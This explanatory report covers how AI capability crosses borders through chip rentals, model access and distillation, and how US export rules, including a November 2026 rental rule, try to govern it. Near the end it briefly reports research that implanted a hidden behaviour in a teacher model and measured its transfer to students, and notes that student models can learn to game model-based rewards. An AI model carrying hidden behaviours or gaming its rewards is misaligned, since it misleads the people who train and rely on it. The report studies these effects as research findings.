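# Exported AI services and government leverage over AI

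## How AI capability crosses borders and what governments control

A firm exports an AI service when it lets customers abroad use its chips or trained models over a network without transferring either to them. A company in Brazil that pays for an American chatbot to check its contracts is buying such a service, and so is a Chinese developer that trains a model on processors in a data centre outside China.

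Governments came late to the trade in AI services, and their controls on AI grew out of older rules about goods and know-how. Since 2022 the most important controls, those of the United States, have applied mainly to the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Exported services might undo those controls, or they might give the sellers' governments new power, depending largely on what the customer still has after the seller stops providing the service.

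### Who holds what afterwards

The simplest thing to send abroad is the chip itself. Once a foreign data centre has bought and installed several thousand AI processors, it decides who runs what on them. The seller can refuse support or the next generation of chips, but it has no ordinary way to get the old ones back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for controlling compute, and the mechanisms it discusses include hardware that an authority could restrict remotely. The paper presents this as an illustration, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which such mechanisms would be desirable.

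Most users of AI chips rent them from a cloud provider, which keeps the machines in its own buildings. The customer sends instructions and data over the network and gets results back. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever physically possesses a chip can shut others out of it, if necessary by disconnecting the cable or the power. In a rental, the provider still has possession, so it can end the service in an afternoon, but that doesn't undo the work already done. If the customer has spent three months training a model on the rented machines, the finished model is a file that the customer can copy home before the account is closed.

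That file contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model without the developer's help. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their weights secret, but thieves may steal them. Nobody can recall copies once they have been published or stolen, and it is hard even to find where they are running, because a single copy needs relatively little compute.

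Developers who keep their weights secret sell model access instead. The model runs on the provider's own computers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their software send requests automatically. The provider can refuse a request, slow a customer down or close the account. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe such access as a privilege for any state without a leading AI developer of its own, which the producing state can withdraw in days and without notice. They had in mind the US order of June 2026, after which the developer Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide.

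Customers who lose access to a model keep the answers it has already given them, such as a program, a translation or an analysis of a faulty network. Most customers want the answers for their own sake, as they would from a hired expert (direct use). But a customer can also collect answers in bulk and train another model on them (distillation), and may then keep some of the seller's capability after the account closes.

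AI capability also moves with people. An engineer who has trained large models in California and moves to a firm in Beijing brings skills and unwritten lessons. The old employer can sue over stolen files but cannot remove what the engineer knows.

"Taking back" therefore covers two different powers. Sellers of rented compute and model access can cut off access at any moment, but they cannot take back what the buyer has already obtained through it. Chips, weights and people involve no ongoing access to cut off, so the only power is to refuse a future sale or hire.

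### Why governments chose compute

Developers make a model out of data, algorithms and compute, and they need skilled people to put these together. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI, or to keep an eye on it, could in principle act on any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is much the easiest to govern, and they rest the argument on four properties. A thing is detectable if outsiders can find it, excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if an inspector can measure how much of it someone has. The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain, with few firms able to make the thing. Their ratings cover the inputs and also the trained model that comes out at the end:

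| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute scores highly for physical reasons. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw enough electricity to need their own permits. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their specifications. Each chip also has a finite output, so the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to others. By contrast, once someone has published a paper or a dataset, any number of people can copy and use it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s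 and failed. Talent has no good unit of measurement (citation scores favour older researchers and some fields over others), and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control people.

The middling score for a trained model seems to average two quite different situations: weights on a developer's own servers, which outsiders can get only by stealing them, and weights already in circulation, which nobody can withhold.

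The argument matters in practice because a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American designer Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual AI chip. The market's concentration had changed little by the end of 2025, when three US firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI compute capacity, according to figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Nvidia's chips accounted for 67%, Google's for 18% and Amazon's for 11%.

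Critics doubt that this position will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and to better algorithms, which let developers do more with less hardware. Its main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built strong models cheaply despite the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the controls cost chip firms revenue, provoke Chinese retaliation in critical minerals, and make a common regime for AI safety less likely. Sastry and colleagues also list algorithmic progress and evasion among the limits of their approach, so they and the critics differ mostly in degree. The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek used the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to fall just inside the American limits. Its success is evidence that the limits were loose, more than evidence of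 what a developer could do without good chips.

Governments have also applied the argument unevenly. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, so a government gives up that power when it lets the chip leave the country, but keeps it within reach when domestic firms rent the chip out from home. By this reasoning, rentals should be easier to govern than exports, yet American controls began with chip shipments. Sastry and colleagues do discuss requiring cloud providers to report large training runs.

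### The chip controls in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too, partly by using total processing performance (TPP), a measure based on operations per second and the bit length of each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20. In 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth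 memory and extended its authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a worldwide licensing system for chips and a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The administration also loosened policy towards China. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for the stronger H200 case by case, and the government collects 25% through an import tariff, according to Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed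 the 2025 framework, including its export classification for weights, in November 2026. The same rule was the first to require licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms.

Through all these changes until that last rule, BIS based its restrictions mainly on what a chip could do, where it was going and who was buying it, and gave little weight to how far the user was from the chip.

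### What US law counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also covers deemed exports, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology (roughly, the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item) or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Chinese engineer in Texas reads the production plans for a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to China. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, counts conversation and hands-on training as releases too.

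The United States controls know-how inside the country mainly through deemed export rules, and otherwise through visas. The export rules have wide exemptions. They do not cover US citizens, permanent residents or refugees with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page. They also exempt fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Much AI research is of that kind, although leading developers now disclose less about their methods than they once did.

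The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine can run but a person can't easily read. It covers technology and source code, but not the mere operation of a machine. These limits matter a great deal for services. The University of Pittsburgh tells staff that a foreign colleague in the United States may operate controlled equipment without an export licence, as long as nobody discloses the technology behind it. American law therefore distinguished between using a thing and learning how it works before anyone applied that idea to the cloud.

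BIS did so in three advisory opinions, letters that answer a company's question about its own circumstances. In 2008, a provider of grid and cloud computing asked whether it was exporting anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that selling computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not need to ask about a customer's nationality.

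The company had also asked who exports the results of a computation. BIS reasoned that the exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item and receives the main benefit from it. The provider is normally not the exporter, because the customer receives the benefit. But a customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States, so in that case there appears to be no exporter.

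The EAR already restricted remote access in one licence exception, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers "physically or computationally". In the letter, BIS decided that this restriction did not apply to clouds whose software spreads work over many machines, because the provider could not tell which customer was on which machine. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished manuals along with the service would still be exporting those items. It would also need a licence if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that it was directly assisting certain missile work or chemical or biological weapons.

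In its 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed export licence for foreign technicians on its staff who can see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the cloud user.

The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), addresses the case closest to a modern AI model behind an API. It concerned encryption software that foreign users, including governments, would use on an American server without downloading it. The user sends data to the server, which processes the data and returns it. BIS concluded that because no software crosses the border, no software is exported and there is no basis for a licence. It added that there might still be an export of technology, which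 would seem to matter for an AI model whose answer contained controlled technical data.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this last opinion with letting the online software business grow without every customer interaction becoming a potential export. The law firm also stresses that the opinions are narrow, since each rests on the facts in one company's letter and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. The 2009 letter assumed that the provider could not see what its customers were running, which is hardly true of a firm that hosts its own AI model. Still, the opinions shaped the legal position after October 2022. A Chinese company could not receive the best American chips, but the rules generally did not stop it from using the same chips remotely, in the United States or in a third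 country.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

A political theory from before the AI boom helps explain what a government might gain from such services. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic in global networks, because large operators have lower costs and new members join where most others already are. Firms build these hubs for profit or efficiency, but Farrell and Newman identify two other uses for a state with authority over one. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the network. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everyone else, is the power to see what passes through the hub.

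Hosting a network's hub does not automatically let a state demand data from it or shut other countries out. The state also needs jurisdiction over the hub and the right laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. The United States and its allies together could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. On the internet, the United States could make its companies hand over information, even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. The two cases differ more in the law available to the United States than in its economic weight, so Farrell and Newman think their account adds to older ideas about market size and one-to-one dependence. They keep those ideas separate from their own because a state with a large market can also set terms for foreigners who want to sell there, but it does so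 as a buyer.

The theory applies differently to chips and AI services. A government that licenses chip sales has a chokepoint at the moment of sale but sees little of what happens later. A provider of rented compute or model access is a hub for as long as the customer stays. It can cut the customer off at any time and has records of who used what, and a provider of model access can also read the requests. There are few hubs, since just two countries control about 90% of the world's computing power for leading AI systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But the United States did not meet the second condition. BIS had told providers in its 2009 letter that they did not need to ask where their customers came from, and the government gained no panopticon from providers it did not want to monitor customers.

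Other governments also respond to this power. Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany put effort into wireless. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, Farrell and Newman argued that the United States was now learning what it is like to have such power used against it. In July 2025, for example, BIS lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

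### Escape or leash

There are, then, two opposed accounts of what services do to government power over AI.

On one account, exported AI services let capability escape government control. Chips matter because people use them to build and run models, and a developer who can rent chips gets the models despite limits on chip exports. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored a Senate bill to extend export controls to remote access, complained that foreign adversaries could train AI on American chips while BIS had "no authority to require a license". Model access could let even more capability escape, since a foreign user benefits from the strongest chips and weights without holding either, and may keep enough of the model's answers to improve a rival model.

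Another view is that exporting AI as a service keeps the capability under the seller's control, because customers must stay on good terms with the provider to keep their access, whereas chip buyers are independent once the chips are delivered. Chatham House argues for using this control to check who accesses advanced systems through the cloud and to limit what they may ask of a model and at what scale. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the customer's dependence as a national security vulnerability for every state that relies on foreign models.

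The escape account best fits channels that leave the customer with something durable, such as the weights of a model trained on rented machines. The leash account best fits those where the customer needs new output every day and has no comparable supplier. It also assumes that the provider knows who the customer is, although shell companies and resellers can hide this, and that the government can lawfully order the provider to cut off service. The government needs that authority because the provider controls the service and earns money by continuing it.

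## Chinese developers renting US chips in other countries

Chinese developers have most clearly got around the US chip controls by renting compute abroad. From October 2022 until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia, train a model on them and bring the weights back to China.

### Three arrangements

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that a Chinese company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. Four of the company's engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, holding 4.8 petabytes of training data. They planned to carry home a few hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

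The same newspaper traced a deal in Jakarta in November 2025. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, paid about $100 million for 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100. Each rack held 72 chips, for a total of about 2,300. INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai, was the customer for the computing power but never owned the chips.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, worked on a far larger scale. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At the price Indosat paid, that would buy around 275,000 chips. A headline carried with The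 Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links Megaspeed's former head to a lower figure, "$7 billion-plus" in Nvidia chip sales to China.

US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips into China itself, which would be illegal. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The case shows why even lawful rental worries officials. When a company orders tens of thousands of chips for Malaysia, they can't tell from the order alone whether it plans to rent them out or smuggle them.

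This overlap also makes the rental trade hard to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that "ultimately ended up in China" draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is probably between 750,000 and a million chips, but it excludes those that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Most evidence on rentals concerns single deals. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

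### Why the route was open

Each step in the Jakarta deal was the kind that US law allowed. The chips could go to Indonesia without a licence because the Trump administration was not enforcing the worldwide licensing system of January 2025. The buyer was Indonesian, and the rental was a service, which BIS's 2009 advisory opinion had placed outside the export rules.

Parekh calls the Malaysian route "legal by design" and argues that the US government mostly chose this system, for good reasons. "Chose" may be a little strong for 2022, when the controls followed the older habit of regulating goods. It is fair for the later years, when everyone involved knew about the rentals and BIS left its advisory opinions in place.

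Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. Existing law lets BIS require licences when an item leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or changes hands or is put to a new use within one. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could regulate letting a Chinese customer log in to chips, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them.

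The bill would settle whether BIS has the power to regulate these rentals, but BIS would still have to write the rules before any rental was banned. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

### The guidance of May 2026

The law was stricter about Chinese companies owning chips abroad through a subsidiary than about renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, but not to a Singapore company without such a parent.

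The January 2025 framework unintentionally put that requirement in doubt. For the most powerful class of chips, it moved the requirement into a different section of the regulations, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements. A law firm's note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), describes confusion in the industry over whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

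On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that the older licence requirement still applied. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) limited non-enforcement to chips for companies not headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS added that bona fide data centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

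The guidance barred subsidiaries from buying the chips, which may already have been prohibited, but it did not restrict rentals. The same Singapore subsidiary could rent all of the chips if a Malaysian company owned them.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is this administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The week before, Treasury Secretary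 Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not easily regulate the rental without a new statute, so it regulated the chips being rented. The new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the sender has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre giving Chinese customers a significant volume of computing power. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main terms.

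BIS treats a customer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the same test as in the May guidance. The test also applies to the rest of Country Group D:5, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, and to Macau. It covers "direct or indirect" access, which would include access through a reseller. A company that its Chinese founders actually run from a head office in Singapore would seem not to count as Chinese, though BIS also expects data centres to look into any ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

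The threshold for a significant amount of computing power is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Operators must also count across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and how BIS calculates the total as key issues on which companies should consider submitting comments. It is unclear whether two unrelated Chinese tenants, each below the threshold, would together put a data centre above it. BIS's description refers to access for "an entity", which suggests counting by customer, but its summary refers to volumes supplied to "companies".

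If a data centre abroad imports chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for that change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content does not apply.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". If the chips have already arrived and their use hasn't changed, it is hard to identify any export or transfer to license, so BIS relies on the threat that the operator may not get more chips.

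The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to pick what each user sees. BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat. The exception exempts a large commercial use of AI chips by Chinese internet companies, but it also gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommendation, and the operator may have no easy way to check.

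Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement applies to all buyers except those with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, who are exempt if the seller files reports (monthly, according to Stan).

BIS will review applications for Chinese rentals case by case, with no announced presumption of refusal. The administration can therefore allow some of them, much as it has allowed sales of the H200 chip to China since January. This makes the policy more flexible than John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has suggested. He welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), claiming that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The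 rule lets the US government allow or block a route that was previously open, and bargain over it.

The rule appears not to cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, so there is no export, re-export or foreign transfer to license, even if a Chinese company then rents it. BIS describes the rule as a control on overseas data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States too.

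### What fits under the threshold

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The standard server version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but it applies only to matrices in which many of the entries are zero, and the export rules don't count it. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

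The 12,000,000 TPP threshold allows about the same amount of computing on any model of chip, a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. A customer who rents newer Blackwell chips reaches the threshold with about 300, but they do the same total work. Over a month of 2.6 million seconds, the peak would come to about 2 × 10^24 operations. Real training runs lose much of this while chips wait for data or for each other. Meta reported using 38 to 43% of peak speed when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on H100s, so 40% is a reasonable assumption, which leaves about 8 × 10^23 operations a month.

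A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, would then take about ten and a half years. This estimate depends most on the assumed bit length. Developers can do much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model, which makes the chips twice as fast for the same TPP. The run would still take more than five years, and the model would be useless by then.

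The two rentals with known chip counts were both above the line:

| | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^26 operations (16-bit, 40% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rental without a licence | about 760 H100s | 1 | 10.5 years |
| Malaysia, 2025 | about 2,400, if H100s | 3.2 | 3.3 years |
| Jakarta, 2025 | about 2,300 Blackwells | 7.7 | 16 months |

A developer would need about 32,000 H100s, or 42 times the threshold, to finish such a run in three months. Chinese companies that obey the rule therefore can't train the largest models on unlicensed rentals.

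But much useful work takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. DeepSeek finished the run in two months. On 760 chips it would take five, which is slow but possible. DeepSeek then used 512 H800s to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. All of that training would fit under the threshold, as would many experiments and fine-tuning runs.

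The January 2025 framework had a comparable limit, which would have let a single buyer in most countries import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an ordinary licence, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit, but Chinese-owned buyers were not eligible for the exception. The new rule is looser than the law on purchases, under which a Chinese subsidiary needs a licence to buy even one chip.

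### Does selling answers count?

Instead of renting machines, a Chinese company might pay to send questions to a model that someone else runs. BIS has not clearly settled whether § 744.24 can cover this, and the wording gives some support to both readings.

On the broad reading, the rule applies because the provider's chips do work for a Chinese company, and the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" such a company. BIS also wants to prevent the running of advanced models, not only their training. The exception for recommender systems supports this reading too. A recommender uses most of its computing power to produce results for users, so BIS would hardly need to exempt it if the rule covered only training.

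These points show that the rule covers inference (running a finished model) when a Chinese company rents the machines and runs its own model on them, but not that it covers buying a model's output through an API. An API customer receives text or code and can't choose what program runs on the chips, and BIS's summary and its description of the control mention only computing power. BIS's 2014 opinion on software that foreigners use on an American server also seems to survive. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley finds that the new rule narrows BIS's older position without entirely overturning it.

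The threshold is also hard to apply to model access. A provider serves thousands of customers from the same pool of chips and doesn't set aside 760 of them for any one customer. And if the model runs in the United States, no chips are exported.

The better reading is that the rule does not cover ordinary model access. It is less clear whether it covers a provider that sets aside a large block of chips overseas to run its model for one Chinese client. That client has the use of a known quantity of computing power, so a cautious provider would apply for a licence. Otherwise, the US government has restricted renting out the chips but lets providers set their own policies on selling what the chips produce.

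### Objections and replies

Enforcement is a concern because BIS cannot inspect every data centre in Johor, and the licence requirement depends on what sellers and operators know about tenants, who may hide behind shell companies. But BIS now requires data centres to find out who their end users are, whereas under the 2009 opinion providers did not have to ask. Data centres also have a strong motive to comply, because one that cannot get next year's chips will soon lose its customers.

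Early evidence suggests that this motive works, though it may make sellers too cautious. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, within ten days of the rule's publication, Nvidia's sellers had told smaller cloud companies they would not supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The legal threshold is 760 chips, but refusing all Chinese business is easier for a seller than counting TPP across a customer's sites.

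Caution of this kind costs money. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed deals may go ahead with licences, and chips that Chinese tenants give up can go to other customers while demand stays high, so the total shouldn't be read as a permanent loss to American firms. The longer-term effect is harder to estimate, because Chinese developers who lose rented Nvidia chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. Every chip control has this problem, but it may be worse for controls on rentals, because rented hardware at least stayed outside China, where somebody could switch it off.

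The five added countries have a separate complaint, which is that the rule favours American companies. A Malaysian data centre company now needs a licence for its chips even if it has never had a Chinese customer, while an American competitor in Malaysia can import the same chips by meeting the reporting requirement. BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The argument for the rule is that diversion was most likely in these countries, and that the US government can more easily get records from American companies and punish them. The rental control in § 744.24 also applies to American companies. But the exemption makes American cloud companies the easiest source of advanced computing in the five countries, so their governments will depend more on the United States whatever happens to Chinese rentals.

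Finally, a Chinese developer could rent 750 chips from each of many unrelated operators. This is a poor plan for one large training run because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is slow between distant sites, and connecting the sites closely enough could turn them into linked data centres. Researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, but a run spread over 42 separate rentals would still be awkward and quite conspicuous.

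Splitting work across data centres is much more effective for jobs that are already separate, such as answering users' questions, testing small models or generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule also covers running models overseas above the threshold, but a developer can spread that work over many small data centres with little loss if it can find operators whose suppliers still let them take Chinese customers.

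## What a model can learn from another model's answers

The November rule restricts renting out chips abroad but probably doesn't restrict ordinary access to models. A Chinese developer can therefore still use distillation, buying answers from an American model (the teacher) to train its own (the student). The effect on the chip controls depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student can learn from the answers, and on how much work the student's developer still has to do.

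### Probabilities and text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student learns from all of those probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Without an optional setting that flattens the probabilities, the loss for each token is

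loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

Someone who buys model access normally gets only the text. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers, throws out the poor ones and trains the student to predict what is left, token by token. The loss is now

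loss = −log q(x)

where x is the token the teacher actually wrote. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, prefers to call this training on synthetic data, because companies that sell access don't expose what the original method needs.

Suppose the text so far is "The bridge closed because of". The teacher gives "flooding" 60%, "ice" 30% and "repairs" 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The student's loss on the full probabilities is 1.40. If the teacher writes "flooding", the student's loss on the text is 1.61, and the text doesn't show that "ice" was a good second choice. If the teacher finished the sentence thousands of times, the loss on the text would also average 1.40. The student can therefore learn the same probabilities from text, but it needs many more tokens.

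*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much is lost when a student model trains on a teacher's text alone, without its full probabilities. Researchers implanted a hidden behaviour in a teacher and measured how strongly it appeared in students. Students trained on text alone showed the behaviour 77% as strongly as those trained on full probabilities in one set-up, and 49% as strongly in another. Ordinary skills may transfer differently.

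### Working, grades and tasks

The teacher model's reasoning is often the most valuable text to copy. If the teacher solves a problem in 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the student model gets 2,000 examples of what to write next, whereas a final answer of "42" alone gives it almost nothing to learn from.

A teacher can also judge data and answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data and to grade a student's work during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a student has translated a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking it takes a capable model. Wildeford and Bearman add in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that developers have a teacher rank pairs of answers and use the rankings as rewards.

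A known weakness of rewards from a model is that the student may learn to score well without doing the task. DeepSeek had this problem with its own model-based rewards and used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout a large training run.

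Finally, a teacher can write the tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of problems, each with some way to check the result, and Lambert thinks good prompts are often the hardest part to get. The student learns from its own attempts at the teacher's problems rather than by imitating the teacher's solutions, so the teacher's ability limits it less.

### From ChatGPT copies to reasoning models

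The first copies disappointed people who tested them closely. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy lists, but on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving they did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

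In the same study, imitation worked on a narrower task. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few sample questions about facts found in Wikipedia and had it write 6,000 more, with answers. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on a test of such questions from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Training on the broad conversations had lowered it to 15%. The researchers concluded that imitation works for a specific skill, but that a developer who wants general ability should build a better base model (the model before this kind of training).

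By 2025 the base models were much better and teacher models had begun to show long reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model reason through them, and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. DeepSeek similarly trained several small models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own R1 model.

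| Model | Examples from the teacher | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, 32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
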